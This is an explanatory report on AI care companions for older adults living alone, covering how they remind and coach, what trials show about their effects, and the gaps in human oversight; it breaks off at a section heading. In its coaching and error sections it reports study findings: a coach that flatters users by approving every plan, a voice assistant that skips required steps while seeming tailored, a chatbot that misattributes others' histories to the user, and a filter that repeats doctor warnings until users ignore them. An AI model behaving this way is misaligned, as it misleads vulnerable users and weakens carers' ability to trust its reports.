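# AI care companions that coach and remind around the clock: attachment, dependence and human oversight

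## What AI care companions are and who uses them

An AI care companion is a conversational AI system that provides reminders, coaching and company over weeks or years to someone who needs support. It can be a small robot, a doll or just a voice on the telephone. Most users are older adults living alone, and public agencies in South Korea and parts of the United States supply the companions.

A widow who lives alone might use ElliQ, a lamp-like tabletop robot from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, throughout the day. In the morning it might light up, turn towards her chair and ask how she slept. Later it reminds her to take her medicine and suggests a chair-exercise routine. Dena Divelbiss, a 63-year-old user in Maryland, has ten medications to keep track of, according to AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*. In the evening the robot starts a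 conversation about the widow's day, in which her cat may come up by name, and overnight it is the only thing in the house that will answer if she speaks.

Use is unsupervised for most of that day and all of the night, meaning that no carer, clinician or operator is present or following the conversation live.

### What sets a care companion apart

An alarm pendant only connects its wearer to a call centre when pressed. South Korea's health ministry has a newer version, an emergency-safety service that uses AI. The security firm KT Telecop began running it nationwide in November 2026 for about 100,000 households of disabled people and older people living alone, according to *KT텔레캅, 769억 규모 사업 수주..독거노인·장애인 10만 가구 돌본다* (2026) in the business daily 이데일리. The service is designed for rescue, whereas an AI care companion may also summon help but spends nearly all its time on other things.

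A plain voice assistant responds only to commands, while a care companion also issues proactive prompts, which are messages it starts itself, on a schedule or because of something it has sensed or stored. The two categories overlap. According to smartcity.go.kr's *제주도 홀로 사는 노인 위한 인공지능 스마트 돌봄* (2024), Jeju Province gives older people who live alone AI speakers that play music, remind them about medicine, and connect them to 119, the Korean emergency number, when they say a phrase such as "save me".

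Chatbots for entertainment or romance, such as Replika, can also talk at any hour. *A New Era of Care* (2026), the National Council on Aging's survey of AI in American home care, notes that their makers built them for general consumers, not for clinical or social care. General chatbots such as ChatGPT fall between these and care companions. According to the council's *Can AI Help Older Adults Age Well?*, a companion differs from a general chatbot by combining conversation with wellness prompts, family calls and links to telehealth. Companion makers are trying to make interaction more personal and persistent, and the same article argues that the need for safeguards grows as it becomes so.

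Makers are most careful about the boundary between companions and medical devices. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) describes the robot as "meant to be a consumer device and not a medical device". Dor Skuler, chief executive of ElliQ's maker, Intuition Robotics, co-wrote the paper. The company does not intend ElliQ to detect, diagnose or treat any condition. But the paper lists health reminders and well-being assessments among the robot's activities, and describes a weekly report that patients can share with their doctor. The maker therefore classifies ElliQ by its stated purpose, even though many of its functions relate to health. Google, by contrast, makes a medical claim for the Pixel Watch 3's loss-of-pulse detection, which the US Food and Drug Administration cleared in February 2025.

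### A robot, a doll and a telephone call

ElliQ, which Intuition Robotics released in 2022, is the best-documented tabletop robot. It has a camera, a microphone and a touch screen, but it cannot move around or hug anyone. Broadbent and colleagues found that it suits people who live alone and do not consider themselves socially active. Users must be able to speak, hear and touch a screen, which rules out some of the people who need the most care.

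Hyodol is a soft doll in the shape of a seven-year-old child, from a South Korean startup of the same name. Bang Chun-ja, 78, lives alone in Yongin, south of Seoul, and received hers from the municipality. The Star's *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026) reports that the doll greets her when she comes home, entertains her with songs when she is bored, and reminds her about meals and medicine. With the user's prior consent, the company shares some recordings about sleep, mood, meals and pain with welfare workers.

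CareCall, from the Korean internet company Naver, needs no device beyond a phone. It makes automated check-in calls about health, meals, sleep and mood. In the 2022 pilots in Daegu and Incheon, the system called each participant once a week and passed the results to local officials, according to Asia Economy's *Naver Accelerates Nationwide Expansion of 'Clova Care Call' Service*. This weekly contact makes CareCall a different sort of presence from the other two, since a doll stays with its user day and night.

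Care companions also come as wheeled robots and phone apps. *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (Weirton Daily Times, 2026) describes a wheeled robot named Robbie that rolls into Brenda and Brian Marquis's living room in New Hampshire several times a day to suggest exercise. The Korean city of Chungju uses an app on the older person's own smartphone instead of a dedicated device.

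### How many, and who pays

Counts of the dolls in use are unreliable. Hyodol says that around 14,500 of its dolls are in use, while the Segye Ilbo reporter 구 (2026), in *7살 손주 ‘효돌이’로 돌봄 주고받는 쌍방향 소통*, gives about 500 across 185 local governments in June 2026. Fewer than three dolls per local government is hard to believe for a public programme, so the larger figure is probably closer to the truth, although it comes from the seller and includes dolls owned by individuals and nursing homes. *‘말벗 AI’에 의존하는 노인들… “챗봇 넘어 진짜 돌봄 로봇 필요* (구, 2026) reports that a rival doll, Chorong-i, is in use in 124 local governments.

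CareCall had 30,000 users in August 2024, twice as many as a year earlier, in 128 cities, counties and districts, according to Asia Economy's *Naver's 'AI Check-in Calls' for Elderly Living Alone*. That is just over half of South Korea's 229 cities, counties and districts, though the user count is now more than two years old. For ElliQ, Broadbent and colleagues count programmes rather than robots. They list 15, including New York State's Office for the Aging, family medicine clinics and Meals on Wheels. Hyodol's and CareCall's figures together come to less than half of the 100,000 households with alarms from the Korean emergency-safety service.

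Users seldom pay for their AI companions themselves. ElliQ costs $60 a month plus a $250 enrolment fee when leased privately, but AARP lists New York, Florida, Michigan, Wisconsin and Washington among the states where agencies provide it free as part of a pilot, and Divelbiss got hers through the Maryland Commission on Aging. Chungju budgeted 13 million won to serve 250 older people until the end of 2026, 서울신문's *충주시 스마트폰 앱으로 어르신 돌봄 강화한다* (2026) reports. With a September start, that is about 13,000 won per person per month, or roughly ten US dollars. A companion can be this cheap when the city has no hardware to buy. CareCall's customers have mostly been local governments, but that may be changing. *네이버, 의료 AI 이어 시니어 케어까지···헬스케어 사업판 키운다* (유, 2026) reports that Naver's cloud subsidiary recently gave the service its own terms of use and is extending it towards private healthcare.

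A shortage of care workers is behind all this buying. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Dolls, humanoids and artificial caregivers*, cites an OECD figure of 5 long-term care workers per 100 people over 65 across 31 member countries, essentially unchanged for more than a decade. Keeping today's ratio of carers to patients would require a workforce more than 60% larger by 2040. Both figures are second-hand, but buyers also report shortages. Izumo, a Japanese city where nearly 30% of residents are 65 or older, adopted CareCall in June 2025 to make up for a lack of welfare staff, according to Asia Economy's *Naver Cloud Showcases 'Naver Care Call' at Japan's Largest Public Sector Exhibition* (2026).

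Naver (2026) published an evaluation in which Yonsei University researchers put money values on CareCall's effects at the institutions they surveyed. They valued the reduction in telephone time at about 15.5 million won, which is roughly 870 staff hours in total at the hourly wage used in the report. All the administrative savings together made up about 1.4% of the 14.4 billion won of "social value" that the researchers claim. The rest comes from harm they estimate the service helped to avert, which is much harder to measure.

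### Who else uses them

Some people use care companions for reasons other than old age, such as living alone, dementia or chronic illness. CareCall's 2022 pilots in Daegu and Incheon enrolled 150 middle-aged people living alone. The city of Cheongju lends people with dementia 100 Chorong-i dolls, which a public health centre obtained through a national scheme for trying out innovative products (안, 2026, *약 챙기고 말벗까지”…청주시, AI 돌봄로봇 ‘초롱이’ 대여*). Broadbent and colleagues expect a typical ElliQ user to have one or more chronic illnesses, and Divelbiss, who uses ElliQ, has both chronic pain and early-onset Alzheimer's disease.

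AI companions may appeal to people with intellectual and developmental disabilities for a slightly different reason. Karen Herman, who directs the organisation Udac, says in *A New Era of Care* that these people often have parents, case managers and job coaches around them, and that a robot "can feel more neutral" than another authority figure. On mental illness, the same report cites a 2025 randomised trial in which a "friend" chatbot reduced anxiety by 30% to 35%, compared with 45% to 50% for conventional therapy. A nurse recommended the doll to Bang, who had fallen into severe depression after back surgery.

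None of the public programmes above selects users because they have an attention disorder or are recovering from addiction, though timed prompts and company at night would also seem to suit both groups well.

Family carers use general chatbots for the same purpose. Heather Ruby of Howell, Michigan, turned to ChatGPT after her husband's cancer diagnosis and named it "Lloyd". She said it got her through her emotions "in the middle of the night" (Spruill, 2026, *AI is reshaping caregiving. Some see companionship, others warning signs*). The counts above leave out people like her, who use a general chatbot as a care companion without being enrolled in a programme.

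### What is inside

Most current companions generate conversation with a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce a likely continuation of whatever text it receives, one word or piece of a word at a time. Kang's *Naver Launches 'Clova Care Call' AI to Check Emotional Well-being* gives an example from 2021. The system asks what food the person usually enjoys, the person answers kimchi, and the system asks whether they make it themselves. Programmers did not have to write a rule for that follow-up question. The drawback is that the model produces false sentences by the same process as true ones, and just as fluently. Some makers control part of the conversation more tightly. Hyodol, for example, combines ChatGPT with scripts that its founder, Kim Ji-hee, based on interviews with older people.

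A language model on its own carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. The surrounding software makes it seem like an acquaintance by saving facts from earlier talks and adding the relevant ones to the model's input. This is how the name of Divelbiss's cat, Una, comes up again, and CareCall has a similar function. Stored facts make reminders and small talk fit the person, but a wrong fact can turn up in every later conversation.

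A system becomes an agent when its output can trigger actions as well as produce words. ElliQ can start phone calls from a contact list, and software that books clinic appointments would also be an agent. Chungju's service acts in steps, according to *충주시, 9월부터 AI로 24시간 어르신 돌봄 서비스* (소, 2026). If a person's phone goes unused for a long time, the system sends a message to check on them. A phone call follows if needed, and in a crisis a 24-hour control room can arrange an emergency visit. Passing a concern to a human who can act on it is called escalation. That human may be an emergency contact, meaning the relative, friend or worker the service may call when it detects danger.

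Designers decide how much an agent may do without asking. Skuler says that ElliQ "doesn't do anything without a user's permission", and describes a woman who repeatedly told the robot that she felt unwell. It asked whether it could inform her contact person, and she went to hospital, where doctors treated her for a urinary infection that had turned into sepsis. The rule respects the user's wishes, but it relies on the judgement of someone who may be very ill or confused, as people with sepsis can be.

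### Loneliness is not isolation

Programmes tend to promise relief from both loneliness and social isolation, which are different problems. Loneliness is the distress people feel when the quality or quantity of their relationships falls short of what they need, so a person can be lonely in a crowded house. Social isolation is a lack of contact, which an outsider can measure by counting visits and calls. South Korea's "lonely deaths", in which someone dies alone and lies undiscovered for an extended period, are a sign of isolation, whether or not the person felt lonely. The country recorded more than 3,920 of them in 2024.

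A companion can plausibly reduce loneliness without reducing isolation. Bang says she prefers her doll to people, and she still has little contact with her daughter. Oh Sun-hwa, the nurse who recommended the doll, has seen such dolls ease depression, but she told The Star she worries that relatives may visit less if they feel a device is looking after their parents. A survey of how lonely users feel, such as the one behind New York State's widely quoted 95% figure, would not show whether relatives visit less. Some designers try to reduce isolation as well. Meela, a companion at a senior living facility in the Bronx, encourages residents to join activities and talk to other people.

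### The hours that nobody checks

A companion is most useful when no person is available, which is also when nobody else can correct errors. A user who wakes at three in the morning and cannot remember whether she took her tablets may have only the companion to ask. If her daughter were asleep in the next room, the user could ask her instead, and the daughter could also notice if the companion gave a wrong answer or her mother misheard a right one.

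Reviewing conversations afterward helps only in part. Broadbent and colleagues write that family doctors had no time to read detailed daily reports on dozens of patients, so the company worked with a practice on a weekly summary instead. Such a summary can reach the doctor days after an important conversation. Having staff follow every conversation live through the night would avoid this delay, but it would require the workers whose shortage led agencies to buy companions.

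The user is then the only person checking what the companion tells her. Many users can do this well, but the National Council on Aging warns that cognitive decline makes people more vulnerable to misinformation and more likely to rely on advice that no carer or clinician has confirmed. That warning applies to Cheongju's programme, which is lending its hundred dolls to people with dementia.

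## How the companion reminds and coaches

A care companion gives practical help mainly by reminding and coaching. It prompts the user to do something at a particular time and records the user's answer. It also helps the user set a goal, such as walking more, and returns to it over days or weeks. During unsupervised use, the software often has no information except what the user tells it, and many of the failures described below stem from this.

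### The reminder loop

Every reminder begins with a trigger, usually a schedule. *Remindful* (Lai and Mihailidis, 2026) describes a system of the same name for people with dementia who live at home. A family carer creates each reminder in a phone app, choosing how often it recurs, its priority and the room where it should appear. A sensor can also trigger a reminder. *Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2025) presents an exercise-coaching app that reads workouts from the user's smartwatch. Fifteen minutes after each planned activity, the app congratulates the user if the watch has recorded it. Otherwise, it asks the user to mark the activity as complete or reschedule it.

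Designers also have to choose where a reminder appears and how it is worded. Remindful runs on tablets placed around the home, so a prompt about lunch can appear in the kitchen. The wording made a large difference to one user, a man with dementia cared for by his granddaughter. He often didn't realise that the spoken prompts were meant for him, and she wondered whether he thought the sound came from the television. She recalled that once the prompt included his name, his reaction was "oh, like this is about me".

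The tablet then waits for the person to press Done, Do Later or Not Done. After Done, the system may ask a follow-up question. It stores the reminder, the room, the button the person pressed and when they pressed it.

If the person presses Do Later or doesn't respond, the software needs rules for when to repeat the prompt and when to stop. Remindful keeps a prompt active for a limited time, then counts it as missed. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier trial of medicine reminders on Google smart speakers, which kept checking through the day whether the person had taken the dose. If the software stops early, people who are running late get no further reminder, but persistent checking irritates people who have already done the task.

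The last step is telling a carer. Remindful sends alerts to the carer's phone and compiles a daily report of missed reminders. A carer who receives an alert about every late lunch will probably stop reading them, so routine lapses need a different threshold from emergencies. *Tell Me Why, When, and How* (2026), a study of how AI systems should explain themselves to older adults, also separates routine reminders from emergency alerts, because reminders about meals, exercise or errands recur often and carry little risk, whereas an emergency alert calls for immediate action.

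### "Yes" does not mean "done"

Suppose a woman who lives alone takes a blood thinner every morning at eight. The companion prompts her while she is making tea, she says yes, and the software records the dose as taken. If she meant to take it after her tea and then forgot, the record is wrong, and she misses the dose because no further prompt comes. She might instead take the tablet straight away and forget by ten o'clock that she had. The record would then be correct, but she could still take a second dose, which would raise her risk of bleeding.

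At this point she asks the companion whether she has had her tablet. The record is the same whether or not she took it. Answering "yes" will make her miss the dose if she has not taken it, while prompting her again could lead her to take it twice if she has. The companion can truthfully tell her only that she answered yes at eight. It can also suggest that she look in her pill organiser, where an empty compartment is better evidence than either her memory or the record. If that does not settle the matter, a doctor or pharmacist, not a language model, should already have decided which mistake is worse for that medicine.

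Similar exchanges occurred in the smart-speaker trial, in which seven pairs took part for 20 weeks. Each pair was a carer and a person with mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking beyond normal ageing but short of dementia. A typical reply to a reminder was "Are you sure I have not taken it". About 38% of all interactions arose from breakdowns in the conversation, as users repeated themselves, rephrased or asked why they had been reminded. The speakers, which predate large language models, could not use what people told them about changed prescriptions and pill organisers. A current system could interpret such explanations, but without a sensor in the pillbox it still could not detect whether the tablet had been removed.

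The same trial gives reason to doubt a popular measure of success, how often people talk to the system. Zubatiy and colleagues had expected people to talk often to a system that worked well, but found that many conversations ran long because the device had failed to answer the question. Intuition Robotics lists the number of interactions per day on the ElliQ website as one sign of its robot's impact, but that number alone would not distinguish a pleasant chat from an argument about medication.

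### Remindful in two homes

Lai and Mihailidis tested Remindful in two households. That is too few to give a general success rate, but enough to show how an acknowledgement rate can be misleading. The man with the granddaughter lived in a house with several generations of his family. Over four weeks, three tablets delivered 144 reminders, about five a day, and the household acknowledged 120 of them, or 83%. The other man lived in an apartment with his wife, and her brother helped from a distance. Over eight weeks, they received 979 reminders, about 17 a day, and acknowledged 252, or 26%.

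His wife's account points to ordinary causes for the lower figure, rather than more severe dementia or a refusal of help. She had scheduled the reminders around an ideal day, but his actual days included medical appointments, slow journeys home and tasks that he finished after the prompt had disappeared. The clocks changed, which threw off the timing, and a tablet in the bedroom stopped working. The number of prompts may also have played a part, since people who hear 17 a day might not respond to them all, although the study could not test this.

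The records contained errors in both directions. The granddaughter noticed that her grandfather could press Done without doing the task. He also struggled with the buttons. She thought they were too close together, and he said "my finger is too big". In the apartment, the wife sometimes corrected the record when she had seen her husband complete a task that the system counted as missed. He got upset when asked to confirm tasks he believed he had finished, and complained, "I'm telling you I did it and you said I didn't do it."

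Both families still found the system useful, mostly because it helped the carers. The granddaughter said it "kind of saved me the mental burden" of remembering appointments and visitors, and called it "a reminder for the whole house". While she was at work, the notifications reassured her that her grandfather was up and active. The wife said "it's a reminder for me, not for him", since she heard the prompt and went to check. The reports were of little use to her because she was ill herself and could not find time to read them or to note why a reminder had gone unanswered. The percentages were not meaningful without those notes.

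In both homes, much of the benefit depended on a second person hearing the prompt. If a user who lived alone acknowledged prompts at a rate like the couple's, a relative living elsewhere would see about 13 unacknowledged prompts a day without knowing why, because nobody else would be there to correct the record.

### The coaching loop

Bloom is a good example of how coaching works, because its developers have published the whole procedure. Its coach, a chatbot named Beebo, follows a counselling programme that Stanford researchers developed for human coaches, who usually deliver it by telephone.

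In the first conversation, Beebo asks why the person wants to be more active, what they have tried before and what tends to get in the way. It then proposes a plan for the coming week that sets the type, length, intensity and time of each activity, such as a 20-minute walk at eight on three mornings, and asks the person to commit to it. After every conversation, the language model writes a dated summary so the coach can later refer to, for example, a sore foot the person mentioned two weeks earlier.

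The model produces each reply in two steps. It first picks a technique from motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out people's own reasons for change instead of telling them what to do. The technique might be asking an open question, or asking permission before giving advice. The model then follows a second instruction to write a reply using that technique. Suggestions develop through the conversation. When rain spoiled one participant's plans, the participant and Beebo settled on a walk around a shopping mall for the participant instead.

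Notifications arrive every morning and evening and after each planned activity. Once a week, Beebo compares the plan with the watch data and the person's own account. If the person has completed the plan but is still less active than health guidelines recommend, Beebo suggests doing slightly more. If the person hasn't completed the plan, it returns to the obstacles and proposes something easier or a different time.

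### What a fluent coach leaves out

Users can't easily tell whether the coach has skipped a step. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a coach skips steps. They built a voice assistant, ARC, that runs six kinds of session, each with a list of things it must cover. They then asked adults aged 65 to 80 to use it at home on a tablet for three days. Eighty people completed the study, and their 473 sessions lasted six minutes on average.

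The researchers then checked transcripts for fidelity, meaning whether the assistant delivered what the protocol required. They counted each session's planned stages separately from its evidence-based components, the specific techniques taken from established therapies and assessments.

| Session | Planned stages delivered | Evidence-based components delivered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory and thinking check-in | 94.8% | 91–92% |
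| Mental health check-in | 94.3% | 91–92% |
| Guided reminiscence | 89.0% | 85.5% |
| Memory and thinking skills | 68.1% | 80.4% |
| Social wellness | 72.6% | 59.0% |
| Physical wellness | 69.5% | 54.1% |

ARC was good at asking people how they were but much worse at helping them change. In the physical wellness sessions, it left out nearly half of the required techniques, which include drawing out the person's motivation and making a plan of action. These conversations still sounded coherent, and participants generally rated the assistant as useful. ARC also strayed from the protocol more often as a session went on. In physical wellness, the share of off-protocol turns rose from 3% at the start to 38% about two-thirds of the way through. The labels used for these two figures are less reliable than those used for the table.

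ARC also made little use of its memory. Viranda and colleagues compared its replies with its stored notes about each participant. The replies clearly matched the topic of the session, but they were only very slightly closer to the participant's own notes than to other people's notes on the same topic. Participants still felt that ARC had tailored the conversation to them, rating this between 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5. A user's sense that the companion knows her is therefore weak evidence that it is using what she has told it.

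The fidelity figures warrant some caution because another language model did most of the labelling, and a blinded human check covered only 12 conversations. The participants were in fairly good cognitive health and nearly nine in ten had already used a chatbot, so people with memory problems might fare differently. ARC ran on a December 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and newer models may well follow a long procedure more faithfully. The study had no comparison group and did not measure health.

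### Trials of automated coaching

The strongest evidence on whether automated coaching changes behaviour comes from diabetes prevention. *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly referred adults with prediabetes and excess weight to a fully automated programme or one with human coaches, and assessed them after a year. Participants succeeded if they reached one of several targets combining weight loss, physical activity and blood sugar. Among the 368 participants, 31.7% of those referred to the automated programme succeeded, compared with 31.9% of those referred to human coaches, according to the review *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*.

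This met the trial's test for noninferiority, meaning that the automated programme was not worse by more than a margin set in advance. The data do not rule out a disadvantage of up to about eight percentage points. Another review, *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, reports that slightly more people lost at least 5% of their weight with human coaches (20.0% against 16.9%), a difference that the trial did not formally test. More people started the automated programme than started human coaching (93.4% against 82.7%), and more completed it (63.9% against 50.3%). An app is available at once and at any hour, which probably explains some of that gap.

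It is doubtful how much of this applies to care companions. The participants' median age was 58. According to *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*, a later analysis of the same trial, the automated programme consisted of personalised recommendations, educational material, self-monitoring tools and push notifications that adapted to the user. That is closer to a sophisticated reminder system than to a conversational companion. *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Intervention Matches Human Coaching* (Jennings, 2025) dates the start of the trial to October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Although the programme matched human coaches, patients still value human relationships in this kind of support, according to EMJ's *AI Unsatisfying for Diabetes Prevention Coaching*, a report on follow-up research.

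A trial of the Bloom app tested more directly what the conversation adds. Jörke and colleagues randomly assigned 54 people to the full app or a version that had no language model but kept the weekly plan, fixed-text notifications and a picture of a garden that grew as the user completed activities. Over four weeks, both groups became more active. Participants walked about 1,680 more steps a day than before the study, and the proportion getting the recommended 150 minutes of exercise a week rose from 36% to 72%.

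The chatbot gave no visible advantage in activity. The group that had it gained fewer steps, if anything, though the study was too small for that difference to mean much. People with the chatbot spent more than five times as long in the app and ended up believing more strongly that their activity was doing them good. But when asked what had kept them on track, participants in both groups mostly mentioned the plan, the notifications and the garden. Every participant had an app of some kind, so some of the improvement may also come from joining a study and wearing a watch. Bloom gives a public agency deciding what to buy a reason to ask whether a well-designed reminder would achieve most of what the talking coach does.

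### Typical errors

The best-known weakness of language models is that they invent or misplace facts, and memory gives them another way to do so. Garg, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers*, built a chatbot for carers aged 18 to 25. One early version could look up passages from interviews with other carers, and it treated those carers' experiences as the user's own history. The developers reduced the problem by labelling the source of each passage, and eventually removed the lookup. A companion for older people with the same fault could ask a user about a heart operation that someone else had, and a user with a poor memory might not correct it.

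Agreeing with a bad plan is harder to spot because it feels like good service. One Bloom participant complained that the coach "basically just took whatever I said" and never pushed for more, as a good trainer would have. Another felt the opposite, that it was "talking me out of doing the work". Motivational interviewing may make this worse. Coaches using this method are told to respect the client's choices, and a language model that already tends to agree can satisfy that instruction by approving everything. For most Bloom users this meant an easy week, but someone with poor balance who says she will stop using her walking frame needs a coach that objects.

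Makers worry most about companions giving advice outside their remit, and they usually respond with filters. Bloom checks every message for five kinds of harm, including risk of injury and advice beyond the coach's competence, and rewrites any message that fails. On a set of 100 test examples, the filter caught about 95% of the harmful replies, and roughly one in nine of the replies it flagged was harmless. Users noticed the caution. One was told to see a doctor whenever they mentioned feeling unwell ("Go see the doctor. Okay yeah, I know"), and advice repeated this predictably is easy to ignore when it matters.

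The companion's memory can also go out of date. If a doctor stops a medicine on Tuesday and nobody updates the companion, it will still prompt for the old dose on Wednesday. Zhou (2026), in *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services*, argues that stored memory needs upkeep and deletion as well as retrieval, and describes one system that gives entries less weight as they age. But age is a poor guide to which medical entries still matter, because an allergy recorded ten years ago remains relevant even when last month's prescription does not.

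It would be safer to keep the medicine list out of the conversational memory. Zhou reviews home systems in which a language model may propose an action but ordinary software with fixed rules decides whether to carry it out. In a reminder system built this way, the model could choose friendly words for the eight o'clock prompt but could not change the dose, even if the user insisted. A carer or pharmacist would make that change. The list could still be out of date, but one identifiable person would be responsible for correcting it.

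### Prompts that nobody asked for

People with memory problems especially need proactive prompts because they may not remember that help is available. In Zubatiy's earlier trials, the smart speakers generally responded only when someone spoke to them, as commercial speakers usually do. This gave users complete freedom but often left them unable to benefit, and care partners did much of the setup and asking for them.

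Older people say they want a companion to take some initiative. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* (Irfan, Kuoppamäki and Skantze, 2024) describes workshops with 28 Swedish speakers aged 65 and over. The participants hoped for a robot that would mention the day's appointments and report the weather in the morning. They wanted it to talk when they were alone and mostly listen when they had company. But the paper also cites research in which some ElliQ users found its unprompted remarks surprising or annoying, and other studies in which people called proactive robots intrusive, rude or patronising, or felt that the robots threatened their independence.

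Relevance and frequency seem to explain much of the difference. *ProAgent* (2025) describes an assistant for the general public that uses sensors to judge when to offer help. Of the people who tried it, 75% did not find it intrusive and 25% were neutral. Several found simpler versions more intrusive because they spoke too often or at less relevant moments. These results are encouraging, but nine in ten of these people had never used a proactive assistant before, and a novelty may be easier to tolerate than daily comments over a year. Bloom's users grew irritated with repetitive messages within four weeks.

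*Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* (2026) notes that a prompt can be "correct but mistimed, useful but intrusive". The workshop's participants proposed that designers weigh the timing, the stakes, how confident the system is and whether its action can be undone. By that standard, the companion can interrupt a television programme to remind the user about heart medicine, but not to suggest playing trivia. It should hesitate more before messaging the user's daughter than before either of these, because it cannot take the message back.

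Several controls could put these ideas into practice. Zubatiy's current project is Robin, a language-model assistant for people living independently in an assisted living community. Robin checks in twice a day at times the user has chosen, and users can add their own reminders. *Plural Voices, Single Agent* (Chandra and Navneet, 2025) proposes a slider that sets how much a home agent may do without asking, and confirmation at each step for older users. The evidence is thin, consisting of software tests and a workshop with 12 people, so the slider is best treated as a design idea. The participants in the Swedish workshops wanted to be able to delete what the robot had learned about them, particularly errors and painful family matters.

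Letting users choose their check-in times helps, but a missing reply is still hard to interpret. Someone who doesn't respond to Robin's morning check-in may have heard everything she needed, or she may have been in the shower. One new participant asked, "Do I have to do anything or will it just work?" Requiring a reply would make the record more informative but place one more demand on the user.

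It also matters who controls the prompts. In Remindful the carer decides which prompts the system gives and how often, and the husband in the apartment sometimes felt that it was forcing him to do something. A slider would be of little use to him if he could not understand it, and if his wife set it for him, it would reflect her preferences. Perhaps the most a designer can do in such a case is give the person a simple way to refuse a prompt, as the Not Done button does, and make sure that refusing does not lead to repeated prompts.

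### Habit, or a replacement for memory

A reminder that works every day can lead to functional dependence, in which the user relies on the companion for tasks or decisions she would otherwise manage herself. This differs from emotional dependence, in which she relies on it for comfort. A user who dislikes her companion can still depend on it to remind her to take her tablets.

Reminders can build a habit or replace one, depending on what comes to prompt the action. A habit is an action that a familiar situation prompts with little thought. If the companion reminds a user to take her medicine at breakfast every day, breakfast itself may eventually be enough, and she will no longer need the reminder. But the companion's voice may become her only prompt. She could then take every dose for a year and forget on the first morning the internet connection fails. Until that morning, her record would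 be the same as if she had formed a habit.

The only way to tell them apart is to stop the reminders and see what happens. None of the trials described above did this. The Bloom trial lasted four weeks, with notifications throughout. The diabetes trial measured people at the end of a year of continuous access to the app. Intuition Robotics says ElliQ's reminders reinforce adherence to medication, but even if they do, that would not show which of the two processes is at work. A useful experiment would gradually withdraw the prompts for half of the participants and compare the two groups some months later.

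For a healthy adult, building the habit is the better aim. The companion could tie each prompt to an existing daily routine, then prompt less often as the user manages alone. Chandra and Navneet mention gradually reducing support for neurodivergent users, a group that includes people with attention disorders. Learning to manage independently may be just as worthwhile for them. Coaching can also make users depend on the companion to make decisions, as reminders can make them depend on it to remember. A person who asks the coach every morning whether to go for a walk may get more exercise but slightly less practice at deciding for themselves.

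The answer is different for someone whose memory is failing, because here the purpose is to replace memory. Zubatiy's team described a speaker's help as making up for abilities that the person is losing and that an ageing carer can no longer cover. Withdrawing the prompts would remove that help just as the need for it grows. This user needs a reliable substitute for memory and a person who steps in when it fails. The carer may come to depend on the prompts too. The wife who used Remindful as a reminder for herself had one tablet fail during the study, and users get no sign when a prompt fails to arrive.

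Older people seem to recognise this difference. In *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025) showed illustrated stories about helpful home agents to 16 healthy older adults and to nine people in early cognitive decline, who each took part with a family carer. The healthy participants worried that accepting an agent might increase their chances of developing dementia. Those already in decline wanted one, partly because they felt they were becoming a burden and hoped it would help. Reactions to stories can't show how an agent affects the brain, and no study discussed here shows that reminders hasten decline. The fear could still do harm if it puts people off a device that would help them.

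It also complicates the choice of when to introduce the companion. The healthy participants said that if their memory started to fail, they would want an agent that already knew them well. Chang and colleagues point out that learning a new system is very hard during cognitive decline, which is a reason to start early, while the user can still correct the companion's mistakes. But that is also when constant reminders are most likely to displace abilities she still has. The companion could learn her routines early but prompt her sparingly, increasing the prompts only when she begins to miss things.

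Mild cognitive impairment is the hardest case. About a third of people who have it develop dementia within five years, so a doctor cannot be sure at the outset which kind of help a patient will need. Pausing the reminders for a task that is safe to miss, such as watering the plants, would give some indication of how she manages without them and would not risk a missed dose of medicine.

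## Whether care companions reduce loneliness and improve health

Public agencies buy care companions mainly because they hope to make people less lonely and keep them well. The evidence for either benefit is weaker than the publicity suggests. In the most relevant randomised trial, loneliness fell modestly over four weeks, but human operators wrote the robot's personal replies. The best-known figure, a 95% reduction in loneliness among ElliQ users in New York, comes from a survey with no comparison group.

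### How researchers score loneliness

Most studies use the UCLA (University of California, Los Angeles) Loneliness Scale. In *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults*, Bergsträsser, Schmahl and colleagues (2026) found that 55 of the 79 studies they reviewed used it. The full version has 20 questions, each answered on a scale from 1 ("never") to 4 ("often" or "always"). Eleven describe loneliness and nine describe feeling connected to others. Researchers reverse the scores for those nine so that a higher number always means lonelier, then add all the scores for a total between 20 and 80. If someone's answers to three questions each shift one step toward less lonely, her total falls by three points.

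Researchers can only measure loneliness by asking people how lonely they are. Participants know whether they have been given a robot, and they may want to please the people who lent it to them. For this reason, Bergsträsser and colleagues rated all 24 randomised trials in their review at high risk of bias. The problem is hard to avoid and affects trials of choirs and reminiscence groups just as much, but it means that small differences deserve less trust than large ones.

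### Why a control group matters

Dorothy Elicati, an 84-year-old in Pearl River, New York, lost her husband of 65 years in November 2022. The following September, after four months with the robot ElliQ, she wondered whether she "could have made it" without it (Fry, 2023, *She was overwhelmed with loneliness after losing her husband of 65 years*). ElliQ may have helped her, but it arrived about six months after the death, and grief often eases over the first year, so her loneliness might have lessened anyway.

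Comparing scores from before and after cannot show whether the robot helped or people would have improved anyway. People tend to accept help when they feel at their worst, and unusually bad scores tend to return towards a person's normal level even without help, an effect called regression to the mean. A control group followed over the same months without the robot shows how much would have changed regardless. Assigning people to the groups at random makes it likely that the groups were similar at the start.

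If the control group receives nothing, the comparison measures the combined effect of the robot and everything that came with it, including the installation visits and the sense that somebody is taking an interest.

### The Tokyo trial

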